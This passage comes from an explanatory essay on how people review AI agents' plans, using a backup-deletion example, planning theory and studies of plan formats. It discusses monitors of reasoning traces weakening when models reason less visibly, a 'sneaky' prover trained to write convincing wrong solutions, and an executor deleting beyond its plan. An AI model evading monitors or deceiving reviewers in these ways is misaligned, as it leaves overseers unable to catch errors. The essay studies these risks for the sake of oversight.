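If that is right, traces and plans make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Adding b502 to a list of deletions takes almost no thought, so it may not appear in the trace, but the register would reveal it. A harmful plan for a factory wouldn't be revealed by any register, but the planner would probably have to reason at length to design it, leaving more evidence in the trace for a monitor to find. This advantage will shrink if models learn to do harder tasks without writing out their reasoning, and The Stack's report links Astra's less revealing traces to that ability.

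## What a finite plan leaves unsettled

Even an executor that follows its plan exactly can come across something nobody considered during the review. Suppose that on the morning of the clean-up, the company's security team discovers that an intruder altered the web server 92 days ago. Every backup made since then contains the intruder's changes, and all the clean copies are among the 170 web-server backups the manager has approved for deletion. They are over 90 days old and none is under legal hold, so following the plan means deleting them.

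### The incompleteness argument

The intrusion is one case of a general argument, which has three premises:

1. A plan uses a finite vocabulary. The clean-up plan distinguishes backups by name, age and legal hold.
2. The world contains differences that matter to the reviewer but that this vocabulary can't express, such as whether a backup is free of the intruder's changes.
3. The executor may come across these differences and has to respond somehow, even if it just carries on.

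It follows that the plan doesn't settle everything about execution that matters to the reviewer.

A finite plan can cover infinitely many situations, because a short program can fix an output for infinitely many inputs. The condition `age > 90 and id not in held`, for example, gives an answer for every possible backup. But it gives the same answer for some backups that the manager would want to treat differently. Its two yes-or-no tests sort all backups into four classes, and a clean copy of the web server is in the same class as a worthless backup.

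A script with this condition will delete the clean copies, and the only open question is whether the manager would still want it to. If a language model carries out a plan written in English, the action may be uncertain too, because the model might stop when it reads the security team's message. Rice's theorem is about a different limit, the difficulty of working out what a program does. The manager could know exactly which backups the script will delete and still not have thought of an intruder.

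The argument doesn't apply in domains like chess, where the rules fix every fact that can affect the result, so a strategy with a move for every position leaves out nothing that matters to winning. Even where the argument does apply, a plan can settle particular points. For example, if the storage system accepts deletions only for the 288 listed names, the agent can't delete b502, whatever it finds.

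### The frame, qualification and ramification problems

Researchers who tried to describe actions in formal logic ran into three related problems.

| Problem | What is hard to write down | Example from the clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Everything an action leaves unchanged | Deleting b417 doesn't alter the other 999 backups, the vault or the register |
| Qualification | Everything that could prevent an action from working | The network is down, the disk is read-only, or the agent's password has expired |
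| Ramification | Everything an action changes indirectly | Backups that store only the changes since b417 become unusable |

McCarthy and Hayes (1969) named the frame problem in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted to prove that someone who looks up a telephone number and dials it will get into a conversation. The proof didn't work until they assumed that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up the number. With n actions and m changeable facts, they might need mn such assumptions, or 10,000 for 20 actions and 500 facts.

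STRIPS avoids these statements by assuming that an action changes only what its description mentions. This assumption is harder to express in classical logic, where new facts never cancel an earlier conclusion, so a rule can't have an open-ended list of exceptions. Researchers therefore developed logics in which new facts can cancel earlier conclusions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, the technical problem is now more or less solved, with several adequate solutions.

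McCarthy and Hayes also listed ways the telephone call could fail, such as a page missing from the phone book or the telephone system being out of order. They saw that they could extend the list indefinitely. McCarthy, in *Circumscription* (1980), discusses this as the qualification problem and illustrates it with a puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Someone suggests walking to a bridge upstream, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out. When told the intended solution, he objects that the boat might have a leak or no oars.

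McCarthy's method, circumscription, lets a program assume that nothing prevents an action except what follows from the facts it has. For the backups, the rule could be

can-delete(b) ⇔ stored(b) ∧ old(b) ∧ ¬abnormal(b)

The program treats `abnormal(b)` as false unless its facts imply otherwise. If somebody adds that b417 is on a read-only disk and that a read-only disk makes deletion abnormal, the program no longer concludes that it can delete b417.

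Thielscher's *The Qualification Problem* illustrates a flaw in early versions of this method with a robot that glues a block to a table. The robot then can't move the block, which counts as abnormal. A program that only minimizes the number of abnormal facts can equally assume that the gluing failed for no reason, so it can't predict that the block is stuck. Thielscher's solution is to assume away only those abnormal facts that have no cause. The program then assumes that the gluing worked, since nothing caused it to fail, and predicts that the glue will hold the block in place.

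Causes also help with the ramification problem. In an example from Thielscher (1997), in *Ramification and Causality*, a light is on exactly when two switches are both closed. The second switch is closed, and someone closes the first. The light should come on, but the logical rule that connects the three would be equally true if the light stayed off and the second switch sprang open. Thielscher therefore adds a rule with a direction, that closing the first switch causes the light to come on if the second is closed. A similar rule for the backups would be

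deleted(b) causes unusable(d) if depends(d, b)

With this rule and a record of which backups depend on which, a planner would report the damage that a STRIPS description of `delete` could miss.

All these solutions use a model whose facts someone has already chosen. In Thielscher's basic theory, a state assigns true or false to a fixed, finite set of facts. If no fact represents the intruder's changes, no rule can connect them with a deletion. McCarthy recognised a similar limit. People solving a puzzle may take for granted that there is no bridge unless the puzzle mentions one, but someone standing beside a real river should treat the absence of a bridge as a conjecture.

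### Finding the facts that matter

Philosophers often use "frame problem" for the broader difficulty of finding the relevant facts among everything one knows. Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) introduces it with a story about a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot knew this but hadn't worked out that the bomb would come along. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its actions. The bomb explodes when this robot has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot, designed to ignore irrelevant consequences, is still listing thousands of them to ignore when its bomb goes off.

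If a planner listed every side effect it could deduce for each deletion, the manager would have the same trouble. The plan would include the one important entry, but she would probably never reach it.

Nobody can write a permanent list of relevant facts, because relevance depends on the purpose. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. The relevant result is that it can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that the shelf is clear if it is cleaning.

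The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that whether "most things stay the same" is true depends on the choice of words. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on, so turning off the fridge changes a fact about every particle in the universe. Logic alone doesn't exclude fridgeons from a domain model, though nobody would include them. The assumption that little changes is useful only once somebody has chosen a sensible vocabulary, and the incompleteness argument begins with that choice.

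Dennett was writing about programs that reasoned from explicit lists of facts. Current language models are much better at picking out what matters, and nearly any of them would mention the bomb if told it was on the wagon. They should therefore leave fewer ordinary dangers out of their plans. This ability helps much less when the important fact is specific to one company and nobody has told the model, as with an intrusion that the security team discovered that morning.

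### Counting the possible policies

A planner could try to avoid surprises by choosing a response to every situation in advance. Suppose the executor can observe 30 yes-or-no facts and choose among four actions. There are 2³⁰ situations, or about 1.07 billion, and it takes two bits to name one of four actions. The full policy table therefore takes

2 × 2³⁰ = 2³¹ bits ≈ 268 megabytes

A computer can easily store this, but no manager could read it. Each additional fact doubles its size, so with 60 facts it would take up about 288 petabytes.

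Most such tables have no short description either. Each possible table is a different string of 2³¹ bits, and there are too few shorter strings to give every table its own. Fewer than one table in a thousand has a description at least eleven bits shorter than the table itself.

Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), used a similar argument against universal plans, which prescribe an immediate action for every possible situation. He counted the electronic circuits that could represent one. Suppose a circuit has n sensors, g gates and a output signals. Each gate is one of 16 types, and each of its two inputs can come from any gate or sensor, as can each output. This allows at most

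16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

circuits, while the number of universal plans is (2^a)^(2^n). With 30 sensors and two output signals, which are enough to name four actions, there aren't enough circuits to go round until g reaches about 39 million. Ginsberg concluded that the number of gates generally grows exponentially with the number of sensors.

Marcel Schoppers, who coined the term "universal plan", had argued for such plans with the example of a baby who keeps moving the blocks a robot is trying to stack. Ginsberg replied that a sensible response depends on much more than where the blocks are, including whose baby it is. A person whose first block keeps disappearing might lock the baby in the bathroom, or carry both blocks at once.

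The counting argument is weak because a useful policy isn't a table picked at random. Schoppers defended universal plans partly by arguing that real planning problems have structure. The clean-up rule, for instance, depends only on age and legal hold, so the other 28 facts make no difference and its billion entries reduce to four rows. One of Ginsberg's hard cases was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 9! = 362,880 situations. In reply, *Penguins Can Make Cake* describes a program called Blockhead that solves this problem efficiently.

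However, a policy can look short because most of the computation is in evaluating its terms. Ginsberg complained that another researcher, Nils Nilsson, had found a plan for the fruitcake problem only by giving the robot special sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move first to clear another. A planner could similarly shorten the clean-up to "delete b if `safe_to_delete(b)`". The manager should then ask how the executor works out which backups are safe, because the rule leaves all the difficult decisions to `safe_to_delete`.

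Structure doesn't guarantee a short plan either. *Limits for Compact Representation of Plans* (Backstrom and Jonsson, 2011) notes that some restricted planning problems have exponentially long plans that always have a compact version, but proves that this isn't true of planning in general.

Ginsberg did not object to preparing for likely events, or even for all the "vaguely likely" ones. He thought an agent also needs a way to work out what to do when none of its prepared responses fits. So if the manager approves a plan and lets the executor replan by itself, she is also approving its method of replanning, which she may never have seen.

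### Plans as programs and plans as resources

In his reply to Ginsberg, Chapman questioned whether agents need plans at all. He and several other researchers had concluded in 1985 that agents can act without plans or planning, and that neither necessarily helps.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman took a related view in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), arguing that people use a plan as a resource while they act, and that it doesn't determine what they do. Someone about to take a canoe through rapids may plan a route, but once in the water they rely on their skill and respond to the current. Agre and Chapman's *What Are Plans For?* (1990) contrasts the view of plans as programs, which an executor simply runs, with the view of plans as communication, which the executor has to interpret in the present situation.

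In 1993, Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon replied to this line of research, arguing that programs that manipulate symbols can also respond to their surroundings, so situated action doesn't require a wholly different theory. The canoe example also supports Suchman less than it first appears to, because a route chosen from the bank may keep the canoeist away from a waterfall even if it doesn't determine any paddle strokes.

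Suchman was describing how people act, which doesn't settle how much freedom a company should give an AI agent. If the manager approves the clean-up as a program, she approves 288 deletions, but if she approves it as a resource, she is also relying on the executor's judgment, which she can't inspect beforehand. An executor with good judgment would handle the intrusion better than a script would, but one with poor judgment might decide that the web-server backups are contaminated and delete the newer ones as well.

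The philosopher Michael Bratman takes a position in between. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argues that people's plans are typically partial. They settle some matters now, leave others for later, and limit what people can sensibly decide in the meantime. For example, someone who has decided to spend a week in Paris can choose a flight later, but shouldn't agree to a meeting in London that week.

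A partial plan for the clean-up could specify the deletions and leave their order open. This suits a reviewer as long as she knows which points are open. She can leave the unimportant ones to the executor and ask to see its decisions on the others before it acts on them.

### Incomplete contracts

Lawyers and economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what each party should do in every circumstance that matters. The parties may fail to foresee a circumstance or find it too expensive to describe. They may also leave one out because no court could verify whether it had happened.

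Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, suggest that research on incomplete contracts can help explain why AI systems do things their designers didn't want. The objective a designer gives an AI system resembles an incomplete contract, because it rewards some behaviour and leaves out much else that the designer cares about. Human contracts work despite their gaps partly because law and culture supply implied terms. A worker hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase, although the contract doesn't mention vases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that can fill gaps as people do, by drawing on these shared norms.

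A human contractor who heard about the intrusion would probably leave the web-server backups alone and call the company. She would know that no customer would want them deleted that day, and she might worry about being sued. A language model was trained on a lot of text about how contractors behave, so it may well do the same. But the company can't threaten the model with a lawsuit, so it has to rely on the model's training.

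Economists also ask who has residual control, the right to decide what a contract doesn't cover. In the clean-up, this right could belong to the manager, the security team or the executor. If the plan doesn't assign it, the executor has it in practice, because the executor is the one acting when the gap appears.

### Purposes, prohibitions and a duty to ask

A planner can add instructions for unforeseen circumstances, for example by stating the plan's purpose as "reduce storage costs without losing data the company may need". An executor that hears about the intrusion then has a reason to spare the clean copies. But the company may need almost any backup one day, so the executor still has to interpret "may need". A stated purpose can also lead the executor to do too much. If the executor finds 40 more backups that nobody has opened for months, the goal of reducing costs is a reason to delete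 those too.

A default prohibition, such as "delete nothing that isn't on the list", prevents this, and software can enforce it without much interpretation. But it wouldn't protect the clean copies, because they are on the list. A broader rule, such as "don't destroy evidence", might protect them, but only if the executor regards copies made before an intrusion as evidence of it.

The planner could also require the executor to stop and ask the manager what to do if anything important has changed. But the executor first has to learn about the change and recognise that it is important, which Dennett's first robot failed to do with the bomb. Current agents often fail to ask even when they are missing a requirement they need, and asking about every change would waste the manager's time.

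A more specific trigger would be "stop if the security or legal team has opened a new case since approval". This needs less interpretation and would have caught the intrusion, but it covers only the kinds of change somebody anticipated. As with a resource cap, the plan should also describe what an interrupted step would leave behind.

The company can reduce the risk of misinterpretation by letting the executor treat the stated purpose only as a reason to stop and ask, never as a reason to delete something that isn't on the list. If the executor stopped unnecessarily, the company would lose a little time. The executor could still miss the security team's message and remove the clean copies, so the company would still need a hedging action, such as keeping removed backups in a locked folder for a month.

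## How the format of a plan affects error detection

A locked folder limits the damage from flaws nobody could have foreseen. Other flaws, such as a line that deletes b502, are already in the plan when the manager reads it, and the layout may affect whether she notices them. To test a layout, researchers have to measure how well people tell flawed plans from sound ones. This is easily confused with how often people object.

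### Sensitivity and strictness

When a reviewer rejects a flawed plan, that is a detection, and when she rejects a sound one, it is a false alarm. Signal detection theory uses both rates to separate her ability to tell plans apart from her readiness to reject them. It assumes that each plan gives her an impression of how bad it is, and that she rejects any plan above some cut-off. Her impressions of sound plans form a bell curve, and her impressions of flawed plans form the same curve shifted upwards. Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains. It can be calculated as

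d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is about 0.84. If d′ is 0, she can't tell flawed plans from sound ones at all.

Suppose the company tries putting a red border around every deletion:

| | Plain list | Red borders |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans rejected | 60% | 80% |
| Sound plans rejected | 20% | 40% |
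| Calculation | 0.25 − (−0.84) | 0.84 − (−0.25) |
| d′ | about 1.1 | about 1.1 |

The borders made people reject more plans but did not make them better at telling flawed plans from sound ones. A format that did help them tell the two apart might lead them to reject 80% of flawed plans and only 20% of sound ones, a d′ of about 1.7.

Stricter review can still be worthwhile. If 10 of every 100 plans are flawed, reviewers using the borders catch two more flawed plans and raise 18 more false alarms. That is worthwhile if approving a flawed plan does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, which may well be true of permanent deletions. But the company could probably get the same result by telling its reviewers to be stricter.

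Accuracy, the share of all plans judged correctly, also doesn't show whether reviewers see flaws better or have become more suspicious. With 10 flawed plans in 100, accuracy is 78% for the plain list and 62% with borders, but if half the plans are flawed, it is 70% for both. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that equal accuracy can hide a change in how much evidence people require. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the same measures to language models that review other models' work, and notes that a reviewer's accuracy can change for either reason and that the two reasons call for opposite design changes.

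A single detection rate can also combine two kinds of error, wrong steps and missing steps. The manager can check a wrong step, such as the deletion of b502, against the register, but the fault-tree experiments suggest that she can easily overlook a missing one. A format could help with one kind and not the other. A neat diagram, for instance, might make a wrong connection obvious but also make an incomplete plan look finished.

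### Experiments on people reviewing AI plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. In the study, 248 people used an assistant built on GPT-3.5 for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. The assistant presented each plan as a numbered list with sub-steps. Experts had judged three of the plans sound and three flawed. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and about half of them could edit the plans.

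The 127 participants who couldn't edit the plans distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the sound ones, so their d′ was close to zero. One flawed plan put two currency trades into a single step, although the assistant could carry out only one action per step. Participants had learned this rule in a tutorial, but about 84% of this group trusted the plan, which failed every time they used it.

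The comparison is imperfect because all three flawed plans were for tasks that people considered risky, while all three sound ones were for low-risk tasks. One of the flawed plans also led to a correct result in about three quarters of runs, so trusting it was fairly reasonable. But the currency plan shows that people can overlook a fatal flaw in a tidy list.

Letting participants edit the plans improved the currency plan only slightly, from 2.0 to about 2.3 on a five-point scale, and lowered the quality of the three sound plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Participants who could edit also reported more mental effort and less confidence in the plans. Because everyone saw the same format, the study doesn't show whether another format would have worked better.

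*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether questions about a plan help people find its errors. The study gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI plan and a draft based on it. One plan had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step, one had irrelevant steps, and two were sound. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step, a second considered what would happen if an important step failed, a third did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Participants got credit for finding an error only if their written feedback identified it, so rejecting a flawed plan by luck did not count.

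People who looked for assumptions missed significantly fewer errors than those who considered failures, though the effect was small (Cramér's V of 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1). They didn't do significantly better than the control group, so this comparison doesn't show that looking for assumptions helped. In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the four groups ranked in the reverse order for accuracy. The difference between flawed and sound plans was also reversed, so the outcome may have been coded backwards. Participants rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either alone, but doing both didn't make them significantly more accurate.

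Each type of error appeared in a different task, so the study can't show whether wrong steps are easier to find than missing ones. The errors also carried over into the drafts, where participants could have noticed them. In separate interviews with 12 people, only four read the plan first, while five concentrated on the draft, which a manager reviewing a deletion plan would not have.

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to accept or reject plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Participants judged an average of 1.76 out of two plans correctly when a conventional planner wrote them, and 1.52 when GPT-4o did. All of the conventional planner's plans were correct, compared with half of GPT-4o's, so accepting every plan would have scored two with the first planner and one with the second. The results therefore don't show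 that the conventional planner's plans were easier to check.

Adding explanations raised the score for GPT-4o's plans from 1.52 to 1.76, but each explanation stated whether the plan was correct. The result suggests that people make good use of a reliable verdict, such as one from VAL, but it is little evidence of whether explanations help them find errors themselves. Having GPT-4o revise part of the plan didn't significantly change the score.

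### Comparing formats

No published experiment appears to have compared how well people tell flawed AI plans from sound ones when the same plans are presented as prose, lists, graphs, code and diffs. The closest studies used solutions to maths problems and records of finished agent runs.

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Nguyen, 2025) used 125 participants to compare four ways of presenting a model's reasoning about maths problems.

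| Format | Errors detected |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% |
| Interactive program | 82.5% |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% |

People detected errors most often with the graph, which was also the format they preferred. But making the text interactive accounts for 7.1 points of the graph's 12.1-point advantage, so a static graph might help much less. Detection rates also don't show whether the graph led people to reject more correct solutions. The results probably transfer better to wrong steps than to missing ones, because a reader can check a calculation from the problem in front of her, but the manager needs the register to know that a plan fails to account for a legal hold.

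In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check a web-browsing agent's answers. In one experiment, 12 people judged finished runs using three kinds of summary. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers not accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 9 of 23 | 1 of 12 |
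| Text with citations | 12 of 23 | 2 of 12 |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 | 0 of 12 |

People caught more errors with citations than with the flowchart but accepted fewer correct answers, so their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones (d′) was about the same, at roughly 1.0 and 1.1. They did best at both catching errors and accepting correct answers with the list of requirements and assumptions. However, each summary came with different tasks, and a reply of "insufficient information" sometimes counted as correct.

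Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. This is a bad sign for plan review, because reviewers have little except the process to judge before execution.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface that linked the requirements and assumptions to the agent's full record and tested it on 12 new people.

| | Ordinary record | New interface | Effect size (Hedges' g) |
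|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

People found errors faster but were hardly more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident that the answer was right. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy. Researchers would need about 350 independent judgments of flawed work in each format to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of errors people catch, while twelve people judging two wrong answers each provide only 24 judgments.

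Highlighting may have a similar drawback. In *HoT* (2025), people checked a model's answers nearly 25% faster when the reasoning highlighted the facts it relied on, but the highlights also tended to make them believe an answer was correct, which is the opposite of the red borders' effect.

A diagram can also leave out the part that contains the error. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) compared a chat record with a workflow view of finished agent runs. The workflow view gave people little evidence of one error, which was in the content of a CV. Collapsed groups in an expandable plan can hide errors in the same way.

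*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people working with a coding agent whose output was correct, visibly failing or silently flawed. It did not compare formats. Its earlier research with 12 people found that users' oversight often lapsed without their noticing, so planting errors and counting how many reviewers find is a better measure than asking reviewers whether they were careful.

*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) compared plan formats for agents that carry out the plans. With GPT-4.1 mini as both planner and executor, agents scored higher on difficult web tasks with narrative plans than with pseudocode, which resembles a program written in plain words. With other combinations of models, pseudocode did as well or better. Nobody in the study checked the plans for errors, and a format that suits the executor may not suit the reviewer.

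### Evidence from software reviews

Software engineers have long studied how to find errors in documents. In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) tested three ways of reading requirements, which describe what a program should do. Some reviewers used no particular method, some used a checklist, and others followed a scenario, a set of questions aimed at one class of defect, such as missing information or violations of safety properties.

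According to Porter's summary on a University of Maryland page, scenarios helped reviewers find the defects the scenarios targeted without making them worse at finding others. Reviewers with checklists did no better than those without a method. Several research groups repeated the experiment, and *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections* reports Porter and Votta's repetition with professionals. Porter describes the other groups' results as consistent with his own, though he isn't an independent judge of them.

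The findings of these experiments apply fairly well to plans, because a requirements document also describes future behaviour and may leave something out. A checklist for the clean-up might include the question "Have you considered legal holds?", which the manager can answer without looking anything up. With a scenario, she could instead choose a department, list the data it would need after a server failure, and find where the plan keeps each item, which could reveal a missing copy of the payroll backups. But a scenario changes how she reads the plan rather than the plan's format, and somebody has to decide beforehand which class of error it should target.

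The order of the steps may matter too. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) analysed 219,476 proposed code changes on GitHub and found that reviewers left fewer comments on files that appeared later. The later files may have had fewer problems, so the researchers ran an experiment in which 106 people reviewed a change to five files. The first and last files each contained a defect, and about half the participants saw these two files swapped.

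| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| A condition that excluded a case it should have covered | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| A missing `break` statement | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference was statistically significant only for the first defect. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. When asked whether a defect's position had affected their chance of finding it, about three quarters said no.

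The defect in the condition resembles a mistake a planner could easily make, such as writing `> 90` when the policy covers backups that are exactly 90 days old. The missing `break` was noticeable because the neighbouring lines had one, but a missing step in a plan usually has no similar steps beside it to reveal the gap. The experiment also had only one defect of each kind, so it can't show how position affects the detection of omissions in general.

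A later paper, *Does Order Matter?* (2026), also treats file order as an important and neglected factor in review quality. A plan with 288 deletions is much longer than a five-file review, so order could have a larger effect. It seems sensible to put the riskiest steps first and, as with expandable plans, to have a program other than the planner choose the order.

### When explanations reduce overreliance

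Explanations have often failed to reduce overreliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, while some researchers blame biases in human thinking. In five studies, 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much participants earned.

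On this account, an explanation helps when it makes checking easier. A manager can check "The register has no hold on b417" in seconds if it links to the entry, but checking "we considered the legal risks" could take all afternoon. The maze studies support this only indirectly, because anyone can confirm the exit of a maze by tracing the path, while many claims in a plan have no such test. Companies also rarely pay reviewers for each error they find.

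An explanation can be worse than none if people don't check it. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) had people judge factual claims without help, with passages from a search, or with an explanation from ChatGPT.

| Help | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Passages from a search | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |

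On these figures, the explanations beat the passages only if ChatGPT was right more than about 70% of the time. Today's models are right much more often on simple facts, but the manager most needs protection when the planner is wrong. In those cases, an extract from the register would probably help her more than the planner's account of it. The study doesn't cover omissions, because participants were shown each claim.

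### Training models to write solutions people can check

Developers can also train a model to produce work that is easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried this with primary-school maths problems. They call a solution legible if people can follow it well enough to spot any errors, which differs from the meaning of "legible" in robot motion. Training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions hard for people to evaluate in a limited time.

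Their alternative repeats two training stages. First, a small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. Then a larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. The "helpful" prover gets the highest reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, while the "sneaky" prover gets it for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier. In the next round, the verifier trains on solutions from both roles.

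As training went on, people with limited time judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. The first result suggests that work a small model can check is also easier for people to check. But the same process taught a model to write errors that people were more likely to miss, so the experiment doesn't show that people became better at catching a planner that is trying to deceive them.

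The helpful prover solved more problems than the model did before training, but fewer than the version trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy from training for legibility a "legibility tax".

The method needs problems with known answers, so it is hard to apply to most plans. A company could train a planner on PDDL problems and use the plan validator VAL to decide which plans are correct. But if the PDDL domain left out legal holds, training would reward clear, convincing plans that delete b502 despite its legal hold.

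*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) divides the work between two models to try to avoid the loss in accuracy. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, learns to rewrite the solution so that it is easier to check. The rewriting made solutions easier to follow without lowering accuracy, but the paper leaves tests with people to future work. For plans, the executor should run the translated version. Otherwise the manager could approve one thing and get another, as Bybit's signers did.
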